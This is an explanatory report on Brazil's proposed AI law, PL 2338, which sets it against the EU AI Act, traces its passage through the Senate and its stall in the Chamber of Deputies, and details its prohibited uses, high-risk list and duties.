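# Brazil's AI bill and the spread of risk-based AI regulation in Latin America

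## What is risk-based AI regulation?

Bill 2338/2023, usually called PL 2338 (for *projeto de lei*, "bill"), is Brazil's proposed general law on artificial intelligence. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, 2024) and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. It was still there on 5 November 2026, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026).

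Risk-based regulation sorts activities by the harm they could do and sets heavier duties for the more dangerous ones. Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338, takes this approach, as does the best-known law of this kind for AI, the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The idea is much older than AI. In Europe, for example, the maker of a plain bandage can declare on its own that the product meets the rules, while the maker of a pacemaker needs an outside body to check the device before selling it.

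Risk-based AI regulation sets rules mostly according to how a system is used. Such a law would restrict face matching when police use it to pick a suspect out of a crowd, but not when someone uses it to group holiday photos. In the preamble to the EU's AI Act (Recital 26), legislators committed to fitting the rules to "the intensity and scope of the risks" that AI systems can create. Article 3 defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a rare harm can weigh as much as a common one if it is severe enough.

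Hardly anyone does the calculation that definition suggests. Legislators judged the risks in advance and wrote lists of uses, so a company mostly finds its class by checking which list covers its product.

### Other ways to regulate AI

Most governments have so far preferred to state principles for AI, such as fairness, safety and transparency. Nathalie Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. Principles are quick to write and still apply as technology changes. But a job applicant whom a program unfairly rejects can do little with a principle in court, and the company that sold the program cannot tell from it what to test or which records to keep.

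A law can also give rights to everyone affected by an automated decision, whatever the system. In June 2026 a committee of the Chamber of Deputies approved a separate bill that comes close to this model. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), it would let consumers demand human review of automated decisions and deletion of their data, and it would add transparency duties and audits against discrimination. General rights protect people even when legislators forget to list a use, but they tend to help only after the harm is done. A right to review helps people who have already received a bad decision, know that a program made it and have the patience to complain. A duty to test the program before sale also protects people who never find out that a program was involved. PL 2338 includes both kinds of rule.

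Other rules cover single sectors and leave AI to the authority that already knows the field, such as the banking supervisor for credit scoring or the health agency for diagnostic software. Brazil's elections are an example. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026) described companies in July 2026 as stuck between a general law that Congress had postponed until after the October vote and the Superior Electoral Court's strict AI requirements, which were already in force. A court or agency can act that fast because it is dealing with one problem. But this approach leaves gaps, since many uses of AI, such as hiring software, fall under no particular regulator.

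In practice, general AI laws and sector rules overlap, and the boundary between them changes. In July 2026, the EU amended its AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which moved AI in industrial machinery out of most of the Act and back under machinery law. The regulation also required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to write matching safety requirements under machinery law.

### The classes of the EU AI Act

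The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* shows the law as a pyramid with four levels of risk. The top level contains the uses that the EU bans. The European Commission counts nine of these, including social scoring, software that reads employees' emotions at work, scraping faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases and, from December 2026, "nudification" apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

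High-risk systems rank below the banned ones and are legal, but they carry most of the Act's duties. The standard example is software that sorts job applicants' CVs. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a toy, or if it serves a purpose on a list that covers hiring, credit, schooling, policing, border control, the courts and a few other fields. The company that makes it must assess and reduce its risks, use data good enough to avoid discriminatory results, keep automatic logs, write technical documentation, and design the system so that a human can oversee it. These duties begin to apply in December 2027 at the earliest.

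Systems in the third class are subject only to transparency duties. A company that puts a chatbot on its website must make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake (a fabricated image, recording or video that looks real) must label it. The Act adds no rules for the systems at the bottom of the pyramid, which include spam filters and most of the AI systems in use in the EU.

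The pyramid slightly oversimplifies the rules, because one technique can fall into several risk levels at once. For example, a call centre that uses voice-analysis software to infer its own staff's moods breaks the ban, unless it has a medical or safety reason. If it uses the same software on callers, the system is high-risk, and the call centre must also tell callers about it, under a transparency duty that adds to the high-risk ones.

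Much therefore depends on what a system is for, which the Act initially lets the maker decide. The Act calls this the "intended purpose", meaning the use that the maker describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The 2026 amendments give intended purpose more weight. A component now counts as a safety component through its function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or to property. Software that keeps lift doors from closing on a passenger would qualify, but software that only shortens the wait for the lift would not. The EU said it made the change because the older definition risked putting harmless systems in the high-risk class.

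The duties also depend on a company's role. The Act distinguishes the "provider" (referred to in this report as the developer), which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, from the "deployer", which uses the system in its own activity. If a software firm sells a CV sorter to a supermarket chain, the firm, as developer, has to check the data, write the documentation and explain to the supermarket how the tool works. The supermarket, as deployer, has to put a person in charge of overseeing the tool and monitor how it behaves. Both must report serious incidents. Somebody who uses AI for private purposes is neither a developer nor a deployer.

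The split makes sense, since the developer knows how the tool works and the deployer knows whom it affects. It also means that a developer's mistake about the risk class affects the deployer. If the developer wrongly decides that its CV sorter is harmless, the supermarket will probably never learn that it had duties.

A harder objection is that legislators have to set the risk classes by predicting which uses of AI will hurt people, and they will miss some. The EU, for example, had to add its ban on nudification apps two years after it adopted the Act. Martin Ebers (2024) still thinks risk-based regulation is the right approach to AI, but he argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the EU has not followed it consistently enough.

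### Why general-purpose AI fits badly

Unlike a CV sorter, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has no particular intended purpose. The same model can draft a wedding speech, summarise a medical file, rank job applicants and write computer code. Lawyers call this general-purpose AI. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products.

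Risk-based regulation is hard to apply to general-purpose AI models because it classifies a system by its use, and these models have many uses. Legislators could classify a model by the most dangerous thing anyone might do with it, but then every general-purpose model would be high-risk, including a copy used to plan dinners. They could instead classify it by its typical use, but then nearly every model would avoid the high-risk class.

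One way around this is to wait until somebody supplies the use. The EU does this in part. As the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels* page explains, the four levels apply only to AI systems, meaning finished products, while the models inside them have special requirements of their own. A start-up that builds a CV sorter on top of another company's language model is therefore the developer of a high-risk system, with all the duties above. That is consistent, but it is hard on the start-up, which has to answer for a model whose training data it has never seen. (The Act tries to help by making the model's developer hand over technical information.)

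The rules are less clear when nobody builds a product for the task. A manager at the supermarket could paste fifty CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the best five. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties. On paper that covers this case, but the manager may not know about the rule.

Rules that apply only once a model is put to a particular use also do nothing about harms that come from its general abilities. A model that is very good at finding security holes in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who use them to break in, and neither activity is on the EU's list of high-risk uses. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during the negotiations, and the final Act has separate duties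 for these models, with heavier ones for models that carry "systemic risk". The term roughly means the risk of widespread harm that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and spreads through the many products built on them.

The result is a law with two tests. It classifies ordinary systems by their purpose and general-purpose models by their capability and reach. The second test is still arguably based on risk, since a more capable model can plausibly do more damage. But it is harder to apply than the pyramid, which let a company look up its use on a list.

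### How a bill becomes law in Brazil

Brazil's Congress has two chambers, and an ordinary bill like PL 2338 has to pass both. In each, a legislator called a rapporteur takes charge of the bill and writes a report and usually a revised text for the others to vote on. The rapporteur in the Chamber of Deputies is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, who can also draw on other bills on the same subject; the Senate's news service counted 37 attached to PL 2338 in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Under Article 65 of the Constitution, a bill that the second chamber approves unchanged goes to the president, and one that it rejects fails. If the second chamber amends the bill, it returns to the first, which for PL 2338 is the Senate. The senators could then accept or refuse the Chamber's changes but not write new ones. This gives the deputies a reason to agree on the text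 with the Senate beforehand, and in June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, made a vote conditional on such an agreement, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. The president of the Republic then has fifteen working days to sign the bill, which is called sanction, or veto it. If the president does nothing, the bill counts as signed. A veto can remove single articles or paragraphs, but not single words, and Congress can overturn it with an absolute majority of both deputies and senators.

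## How was Brazil's bill drafted, and why is it not yet law?

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced PL 2338 in May 2023, nearly four years after members of Congress began writing AI bills. The Senate took nineteen months to pass it, and it has now been in the Chamber of Deputies for longer than that.

### The early bills

The drafting began in 2019 with Senator Styvenson Valentim's PL 5051/2019, a bill of seven articles. Its most striking rule was that AI systems could only assist human decisions, and that whoever supervised a system would be liable for the damage it caused. Valentim later tried to add the same rule to another senator's bill. Senator Eduardo Gomes, by then the rapporteur for all the Senate's AI bills, rejected the addition because some systems are meant to work without supervision. Gomes (2024), in *Parecer*, gave the examples of digital cameras, which adjust their own settings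 for people who would not know how, and electrical protection systems, which must react faster than a person can.

PL 21/2020, a bill by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck, began in the Chamber of Deputies. Its ten articles defined AI, listed aims and principles, gave public authorities some guidelines and left any detailed rules to the regulators of each sector. The Chamber passed it in September 2021 by 413 votes to 15. The margin was probably so wide because the bill imposed so little. The rapporteur was Luísa Canziani, who now chairs the Chamber's committee on PL 2338.

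In the Senate, Veneziano Vital do Rêgo introduced PL 872/2021, a six-article statement of principles on the ethics of AI. The 17 amendments to it suggest what senators thought it left out. Paulo Paim wanted a study of the effect on jobs before anyone used AI in public or consumer services. Two other senators wanted to ban AI systems that spread false news. Gomes later included versions of both ideas in his own text.

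### The commission of jurists

In early 2022 Pacheco, then president of the Senate, appointed eighteen jurists to help merge these three bills into one. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur. Mendes and two other members, Bruno Bioni and Danilo Doneda, had helped shape the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law of 2018. Another member, Miriam Wimmer, was a director of the ANPD, the authority that enforces the LGPD. The commission had no engineers or computer scientists.

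The jurists did consult people from outside the law. During 2022 they heard more than seventy experts at public hearings and an international seminar, and reviewed 102 written submissions. They also had the Senate's research staff study AI regulation in over thirty countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Their final report, published in December 2022, was more than 900 pages long and included a draft bill. Pacheco adopted most of that draft and introduced it on 3 May 2023 as PL 2338 (the "2023 text").

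The jurists had mostly replaced the three bills rather than merged them. The 2023 text had 45 articles, beginning with definitions and principles, followed by the rights of people affected by AI systems and then the risk classes. Companies would have to classify their own systems through a "preliminary assessment", and systems in the highest class would be banned. Further chapters covered companies' internal controls, liability for damage, the reporting of serious incidents, and a supervisor with the power to impose penalties. The jurists probably put rights before risks partly because of their background in data protection, where the law also starts with people's rights.

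### The Senate committee

In August 2023, Pacheco had the Senate set up a temporary committee to examine the jurists' work together with every other AI bill before the Senate. Carlos Viana chaired it and Gomes became its rapporteur. The official log of the bill, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists ten hearings between 17 October and 1 November alone. Five of the jurists discussed their report at the first hearing. Later hearings included doctors, computer scientists, the telecoms regulator and an official of the European Commission.

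Senators showed little interest in the bill's details at first, proposing six amendments in the thirteen months after Pacheco introduced it. Gomes published a preliminary text for comment in April 2024 and filed his first formal report on 7 June. By 18 June, senators had proposed 99 amendments in total.

A vote now looked close, and Gomes had expanded the bill. His June draft kept the frame of the 2023 text, including the rights, the risk classes, the compulsory preliminary assessment and the algorithmic impact assessment (a documented study of the harm a system could do to people's rights). He added rules for general-purpose AI, a section on protecting workers and a duty to mark AI-generated content. He also proposed the SIA, a national system in which a central authority would work alongside the regulators of each sector.

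Gomes also shortened the list of high-risk biometric systems, arguing that mass use had shown most of them to be fairly harmless. He dropped the bill's special liability rules and left damage caused by AI to the Civil Code and the Consumer Protection Code, which in his view had already proved adequate. But he kept the article that let the authority update the lists of banned and high-risk uses, which Viana, the committee's chair, wanted to delete. Gomes argued that new uses of AI appear faster than Congress can legislate.

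Further versions followed on 18 June and 4 July, with three more hearings in between. The singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat spoke at the 3 July hearing, as did representatives of Google Brasil and the banking federation. The committee had scheduled its debate for 9 July, but that day Senator Marcos Rogério filed requests to postpone the discussion and the vote, and the committee put the bill off.

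Almost nothing happened for the next four and a half months, apart from one more hearing, on self-regulation, and a few amendments. Brazil held municipal elections in October, and Viana was on leave for nearly five months.

Gomes presented his next version on 28 November. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he counted 470 days of work, one preliminary text, four reports, five extensions of the committee's deadline, 149 amendments and more than 2,000 pages of submissions. He also spoke of dozens of public hearings, although the official log lists fourteen (he may have been including the jurists' hearings). He said the committee extended its deadline because every sector had asked for more time, and that the affected industries had been slow to join the debate.

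Where the June draft had mostly added rules, the November one mostly relaxed them:

- The preliminary assessment became good practice instead of a duty, with incentives for companies that carried one out.
- Research, development and testing before a product reached the market fell outside the law, except for testing in real conditions.
- Gomes removed large scale as a criterion for high risk. Most AI systems train on large amounts of data, he argued, so the criterion could have burdened too many of them.
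- Companies no longer had to name an officer in charge of AI governance.

He also told the committee that the classification of high-risk systems would now take account of freedom of expression, a concern of the right. Some changes instead strengthened the text, such as its language on protecting children.

### The last week in the Senate

Viana kept the amendment period open for a few more days, and senators filed 49 more amendments. Gomes revised his text again on 3 and 5 December. Between 28 November and 5 December, the number of amendments he accepted in part rose from 29 to nearly 60. These included one on interactive AI systems that he had rejected on 28 November as a matter for a later law.

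In the most important late change, the final text left the systems that recommend content on large social media platforms off the high-risk list, as right-wing senators had demanded. In his June report, Gomes had named these systems among those needing particular care, since they can skew political debate.

The committee approved the bill on 5 December. The full Senate agreed the same day to treat it as urgent, and voted on 10 December. The Workers' Party (PT), the Progressistas and the Liberal Party, which agree on little else, had each asked for a separate vote on an amendment. All three withdrew their requests, which suggests that the leaders had reached a deal. The Senate recorded four senators as opposed: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta.

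In the same vote, the Senate archived the older bills, including PL 21/2020, which the Chamber had passed three years earlier. If the senators had rewritten and passed PL 21/2020, it would have gone back to the Chamber for the final say. Because they passed their own bill instead, the Senate has the final say on any changes, whether or not anyone planned it that way.

### In the Chamber of Deputies

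The Senate had its revised text ready on 19 December 2024 but sent it to the Chamber only on 17 March 2025. By then, Congress's summer recess and Pacheco's term as Senate president had both ended. Pacheco had been the bill's author and had also decided what the Senate voted on, and nobody in the Chamber has both roles.

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee, which began work in May 2025 with Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Its *Plano de Trabalho* (Comissão Especial, 2025) scheduled ten hearings between 10 June and 9 September. Two were on fundamental rights and new technology, two on infrastructure, funding and regulatory sandboxes (schemes in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision), and two on generative AI and copyright. The other four covered the choice of regulatory model, the SIA, national competitiveness, and AI in public services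 and critical infrastructure. The committee would then hold a seminar in each of Brazil's five regions, followed by an international seminar with possible guests from the EU, the United States, China, India and elsewhere. Ribeiro was to write his report by 25 November 2025, and the committee was to vote before the end of the year.

He missed the deadline by a long way. On 7 June 2026 AI was still among Congress's main business for the coming week, according to *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (Sobreira, 2026). Two days later Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, told journalists there would be no vote that week. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) quotes him giving three reasons: Ribeiro's report was unfinished, the Chamber's agenda was blocked, and talks with the Senate were continuing.

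The Senate text contains provisions to attract data centres, which Viana had pushed for. Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, reported on 17 June that Ribeiro had ruled out writing data-centre incentives into PL 2338 and wanted Congress to give priority to a separate bill containing them. Other deputies had also begun to act on their own, and the narrower consumer-rights bill that TeleSíntese described got through its committee six days later.

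By mid-July the vote had been delayed until after the October election, Startupi reported. Ribeiro was still speaking about the bill in August, during the campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won another term, but the right gained ground in Congress.

Reports since the election have differed on how much priority the government gives the AI bill. On 3 November the legal news service JOTA expected AI regulation to return to the government's agenda in Lula's next term, and JOTA's *O que esperar do governo Lula na Pauta Digital* (2026) listed passing an AI law among the challenges ahead. On 19 November, Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026) reported that the government had made the AI bill a priority for the rest of the year, along with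 quotas for streaming services. Less than a week later, Alves's *Desenrola, big techs e bets* (2026) summed up Lula's year-end priorities as debt relief, the regulation of big tech companies, an end to online betting and the 2027 budget. That summary did not include the AI bill.

Time was short in any case, because the government hoped to pass eight economic bills in less than a month of sittings (Fontes, 2026, *Governo ainda tem 8 projetos econômicos para aprovar até dezembro*). By early December, more than a year after his deadline, Ribeiro had apparently still not published a report, and the Chamber had not voted on PL 2338.

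### Why the bill has stalled

The most direct explanation for the delay is that Ribeiro has not finished his report, and deputies can hardly vote on a text they have not seen. He may be waiting for party leaders to agree on the text, as rapporteurs in Congress often do, and Motta's remarks in June fit that pattern. Lack of information is an unlikely reason, because the Senate had already produced a full draft and thousands of pages of submissions, and the Chamber's committee planned to finish its own hearings by September 2025.

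The blocked agenda can explain only a short delay. Under the Constitution, if the president has asked for urgency on a government bill and the Chamber has not voted on it within 45 days, most other votes have to wait. Provisional measures, which are presidential decrees with immediate legal force, can also block the agenda. The block ends as soon as the deputies vote on the overdue item.

The election explains more of the delay, because deputies spend the months before it campaigning at home. It probably stalled the bill from July to October 2026, much as the municipal elections seem to have done in 2024. But it does not explain why the Chamber missed its own deadline in November 2025, almost a year before the election, or why the bill was still pending a month after it.

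Agreement with the Senate is a more lasting problem. A deputy who loses political support by backing an amendment may gain nothing from it unless senators have agreed to it beforehand. Such a deal is hard to reach because the Senate text consists of concessions from that last week in 2024, and changing one of them could upset the party that won it. The two chambers also have to settle a dispute over whether the constitution allows Congress to propose a regulator.

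Lobbying, like trade pressure from the United States, is harder to assess. It clearly affected the content of the Senate text, since the November concessions responded to amendments that industry had reason to welcome. It also delayed the bill, if Gomes was right that every sector had asked for the extensions. But artists and civil society groups asked for more time as well as technology companies, so the delay cannot be attributed only to companies trying to kill the bill. The best account of lobbying in the Chamber concerns a different bill, on digital markets, which would let Brazil's competition authority impose special duties on the largest platforms. Fleck and Martins (2026), in *Will Brazil Approve Digital Markets Bill Before New Congress Takes Office?*, describe a study that Google commissioned on the European law behind the bill, and branded articles that an association of technology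 firms placed in the Brazilian press. The same association had sent a speaker to the Senate's AI hearings.

The digital markets bill is also the best available test of these explanations, because the Chamber passed this bill on technology companies in the same election year and under heavy lobbying. The government submitted it in September 2025, six months after PL 2338 reached the Chamber. The deputies agreed to treat it as urgent in March 2026, its rapporteur presented his report in July, and Motta was celebrating its approval on 3 December, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*.

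Unlike PL 2338, the digital markets bill started in the Chamber, so the deputies could pass it without a prior deal and will have the last word if the Senate amends it. It is also much narrower. According to Fleck and Martins, its revenue test covers groups that earn more than R$50 billion a year worldwide or R$5 billion in Brazil, and one authority would enforce it. PL 2338 affects banks, hospitals, employers, newspapers, musicians and the police, and nearly every regulator in the country would have a part in it. The need for agreement with the Senate and the number of interested parties therefore look like the main causes of PL 2338's delay, with the election and the blocked agenda adding some months. This is an inference from a single comparison, and the digital markets bill may also have had stronger government backing.

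Motta pointed out that the digital markets bill expressly forbids any interference with content moderation or freedom of expression. The Senate had made a similar concession before passing PL 2338, when it removed recommendation systems from the high-risk list. If Ribeiro's text put them back, it would probably lose votes on the right, which will soon have more of them.

The new Congress takes office in February 2027. The Liberal Party, the Bolsonaro family's party (also abbreviated PL), won 121 seats in the Chamber and 28 in the Senate, making it the largest in both. Fleck and Martins expect any regulation of technology to become extremely difficult from then on. They write that the party could now reject bills, but it would need allies to do so because it won less than a quarter of the Chamber's 513 seats. The bigger danger to PL 2338 is that the party wins the presidency of one or both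 chambers and never schedules the bill. Not all of its members are hostile to the bill, since Gomes, who wrote the Senate text, belongs to the party.

If the deputies do not vote before the recess, the bill will survive, because the Chamber's rules exempt bills from the Senate from being archived at the end of a legislature. The special committee will be dissolved, since temporary committees end with the legislature that created them. The new Chamber would have to choose a rapporteur, who could start again from the Senate text.

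## How does the bill sort AI systems by risk?

The Senate text bans a short list of AI uses, imposes heavy duties on a longer list of high-risk uses and leaves all other systems with a few basic duties. Gomes's *Complementação de Voto* gives the full text of his November 2024 draft and his reasons for it. He revised the draft before the vote, so some of the articles on rights and duties may read slightly differently in the version the Chamber received. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025) reproduces the Chamber's version of the articles on the preliminary assessment and the prohibited uses, and of four items on the high-risk list. The coalition, a group of more than 50 civil society organisations, wrote the booklet to persuade deputies to change these provisions.

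### Which systems the law would cover

Article 1 combines two aims that can conflict: protecting fundamental rights and stimulating innovation and competitiveness. The bill defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that, with some degree of autonomy, infers from the data it receives how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. Campos Thomaz's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Senate text, describes this as covering virtually any software. That description is slightly too broad, because a program that only follows fixed rules arguably infers nothing, but a simple statistical model would count. Senator Rogério Carvalho proposed limiting the law to models too complex for anyone to analyse. Gomes refused because that could have narrowed the law too much.

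Article 1 also exempts four things:

- an individual's private, non-economic use of AI
- systems developed and used solely for national defence
- research, development and testing before a system reaches the market
- services that only store or carry data for AI systems

According to Gomes, the first exemption includes private use of general-purpose and generative AI. Someone who plans a holiday with a chatbot would therefore have no duties under the bill, but the company behind the chatbot would.

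The exemptions for defence and early development fit poorly with the bans in article 13. That article prohibits AI in autonomous weapons, which the November draft defines as systems that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. But the armed forces are the most likely buyers of such weapons, and the bill exempts weapons made only for national defence. The ban might therefore apply to hardly anyone except the police and private security firms. Article 13 also forbids developing a prohibited system, while article 1 exempts development before a system reaches the market. A company could probably build a prohibited system in its laboratory legally, as long as it did not use the system or offer it to anyone.

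The law would still cover some projects, but with lighter duties. Under the November draft, the SIA would have to write simplified rules for open standards and formats (unless they are high-risk), for research that builds up national industry and for projects in the public interest.

Besides developers and deployers, the bill covers distributors, which pass on somebody else's system and must check that the system meets the rules. A deployer or distributor that substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, takes on the developer's duties.

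### The preliminary assessment

Article 12 lets a company choose whether to carry out the preliminary assessment, its own check of a system's risk class, before selling or using the system. Gomes made this step optional in response to an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli, but he rejected another senator's proposal to delete it because he considered it important for sorting systems by risk. Article 12 still lets sector regulators decide when companies may skip the assessment, a power that made sense only while the assessment was compulsory.

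A system's risk class depends on what it does. A CV filter is high-risk, so an employer that used one without ever carrying out the assessment would still have all the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

If a company does the assessment, regulators can count it in the company's favour when they set penalties, and can give the company priority in a conformity assessment, a formal check that a system meets the rules. The November draft also lets the company use the result as evidence of compliance, or attach it to a petition arguing that its system is not high-risk.

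These benefits matter most to companies that expect an assessment to find that their system is not high-risk. A company that suspects its system is high-risk may prefer not to create a record showing that it knew. Under the draft, regulators can partly counter this by ordering an assessment or demanding to see an existing one. They can also reclassify a system after notifying the company and hearing its defence. But they first have to know that the system exists, and the bill's public database of high-risk systems would not help them find systems that nobody had assessed.

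### Prohibited uses

Article 13 sets out the excessive-risk class. Nobody may develop, deploy or use AI:

- to induce people to behave in ways that damage health, safety or other fundamental rights, whether their own or someone else's
- to exploit the vulnerabilities of a person or group with the same kind of result
- to judge from people's personality, characteristics or past behaviour how likely they are to commit a crime or reoffend
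- to make it possible to produce or spread child sexual abuse material, or easier to create it
- as a public authority, to score people on their social behaviour or personality and so decide, illegitimately or disproportionately, who gets goods, services or public benefits
- in autonomous weapons
- to identify people remotely by their biometric features, in real time and in places open to the public, with exceptions

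Social scoring by a private company is not on this list, however intrusive it may be.

The first four bans apply only to systems whose purpose is the harmful result. This condition matters most for child abuse material. The November draft banned every system that made such material possible, whatever its maker intended, but the version that reached the Chamber added the condition. Coalizão Direitos na Rede points out that a tool able to generate abuse images would escape the ban if nobody had built it for that purpose. Under another paragraph of article 13, its developer would still have a weaker duty to take measures against prohibited uses. Senator Alessandro Vieira filed an amendment on child abuse and exploitation the day after the committee vote. Gomes rejected it along with every other amendment still pending before the full Senate, according to Senado Federal.

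The ban on live biometric identification is the longest item, because of its exceptions for the police and the courts. They could use the technology:

- in a criminal investigation or prosecution, if a judge has given reasoned permission in advance, there are reasonable signs that the person took part in the crime, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not a minor one
- to search for victims of crime or missing people, or when there is a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety
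- to catch people in the act of committing a crime that carries more than two years in prison, if they inform a judge immediately
- to recapture fugitives, and to carry out arrest warrants and restrictive measures that a court has ordered

Only the exception for investigations requires a judge to authorize the search itself. The exception for warrants is probably the broadest in practice, because a camera has to check every face in a crowd to find one fugitive. A city that loaded its list of wanted people into its cameras could scan a metro station all day. Article 13 still requires every such use to be proportionate and strictly necessary, and the responsible official has to review what the algorithm inferred.

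The coalition wants a ban with no exceptions for public security. It cites news reports of people the police stopped by mistake, including a man detained at a stadium and an elderly man São Paulo's system confused with a fugitive rapist. Gomes made a similar argument when he refused to delete the ban, saying that remote identification produces false matches, especially for groups that already face discrimination. If he is right, the errors will occur just as often when the police are carrying out a warrant.

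The coalition also objects that the bill does not assign the permitted police uses to any risk class, so it is unclear which duties apply to them. The November draft partly addresses this by requiring an algorithmic impact assessment before a public body uses biometrics to identify people. The body would have to stop using the system if it could not eliminate or substantially reduce the risks.

The bill seems to class predicting crime from personal profiles as both prohibited and high-risk. Article 13 bans systems meant to predict whether someone will offend from their traits or past behaviour. But article 14 lists as high-risk the use of profiles by "administrative authorities" to predict offences during an investigation. Police and the people they profile could therefore disagree over whether such a tool is illegal or only high-risk. The coalition proposes moving the item to the prohibited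 list.

### The high-risk list

Article 14 classifies a system by its purpose and context of use, taking into account how likely and severe the harm is. The table follows the November draft but omits social media recommendation systems, which senators removed before the vote.

| Field | High-risk use | Condition or exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Safety devices in traffic control, water and electricity networks | Serious risk to people's physical safety and of interrupting essential services |
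| Education | Selecting students, assessing their progress, monitoring them | Must be a determining factor in selection; excludes monitoring purely for security |
| Employment | Recruiting, filtering and evaluating candidates; decisions on promotion and dismissal; judging performance | None |
| Essential services | Deciding who gets, keeps or loses a public or private service | The service must count as essential |
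| Emergencies | Ranking calls to services such as the fire brigade and medical assistance | None |
| Courts | Helping judges to investigate facts and apply the law | Risk to individual freedoms and democracy; excludes administrative tasks |
| Vehicles | Autonomous vehicles in public spaces | Serious risk to people's physical safety |
| Health | Assisting diagnosis and medical procedures | Serious risk to physical and mental health |
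| Police data analysis | Searching large data sets for patterns and behavioural profiles | None |
| Investigations | Judging the credibility of evidence; predicting offences from profiles | None |
| Emotions | Recognising emotions from biometric data | Excludes systems that only confirm a person's identity |
| Borders | Assessing who may enter the country | None |

Because the bill attaches conditions to some high-risk fields and not others, a hospital could argue that its diagnostic software is exempt from the high-risk duties because it poses no serious risk to patients, but an employer could not make that argument about a CV filter. The infrastructure item in the November draft also appears to contain a mistake. It covers safety devices only if they are *not* decisive for the result or for the service, which would exclude the most important devices.

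### How regulators could change the list

Under article 15 of the draft, the SIA can classify more uses as high-risk if they meet at least one of eleven criteria. Some criteria cover systems that could unlawfully restrict access to essential services, cause serious harm or discrimination, or significantly affect a vulnerable group. Others cover damage that is hard to reverse, a record of past harm, and systems too opaque for people to supervise easily. The criteria also cover cybersecurity and other systemic harm, human health, children's development, and threats to information, free expression or democracy. One criterion requires regulators to weigh the extent and likelihood of the risks against the safeguards in place and the expected benefits.

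Only one criterion is required, and almost any system that makes decisions about large numbers of people could meet one. The procedure in article 16 is more demanding. Before adding a use, regulators have to study the rule's likely effects and let the public take part, and they have to give companies a transition period.

Each sector's regulator would have the main say in its own market. It could narrow or extend the high-risk category by publishing lists of what does and does not count as high-risk within the fields of article 14. The health regulator, for instance, might include software that detects tumours and leave out software that only sorts scans by date. Articles 15 and 16 do not appear to let a regulator remove a whole field.

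The prohibited list is harder to change than the high-risk list. The coalition reads it as allowing additions but not deletions. However, articles 15 and 16 provide a procedure only for high-risk uses, so it is unclear whether anyone except Congress could add a ban.

The 2023 text listed credit scoring as high-risk, but the Senate text does not. The coalition wants it back on the list because biased scores can unfairly deny people credit. The Central Bank could probably restore it under the criterion on discrimination. It could also decide that credit is an essential private service, which article 14 already covers, although banks would reply that the Senate removed credit scoring on purpose.

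### Duties

Under the November draft, developers, distributors and deployers of any AI system must keep it secure and respect the rights of the people it affects. A system that generates synthetic content, such as images or audio, must put an identifier in that content so that others can check where it came from. Artists can give this notice in the credits if the work is unlikely to spread false information.

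For high-risk systems, the draft divides the work between developer and deployer. The developer has to test for safety, build in tools that record how the system operates, record its own governance measures and give the deployer enough information to interpret the results. The deployer has to document the system's life cycle and the tests for reliability and safety, check the system's results for accuracy and unlawful discrimination, and record how far humans supervised them. Both must take measures against bias, but the draft, using the same words for each, limits this duty to bias that arises from the system's "application". If a court took that literally, a developer might not have to correct bias that came from its training data.

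All of these duties are subject to "reasonable efforts" and the state of the art, and sector regulators can relax or waive them. The limits protect small firms from impossible demands, but they also let a company argue that a test it didn't run would have been unreasonable.

Under article 8 of the draft, human supervision means that the people in charge can understand the system, interpret its results and intervene. A company may replace supervision with other effective measures if it can prove that supervision is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. That exception could matter for systems that make thousands of decisions an hour.

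The algorithmic impact assessment is the most demanding duty. Before a high-risk system reaches the market, the company must identify the system's risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures it will take against the risks, and how well those measures work. It must update the assessment throughout the system's life, and developers must share it with the regulators. Unlike the preliminary assessment, this one is compulsory, though sector regulators can allow a simpler version.

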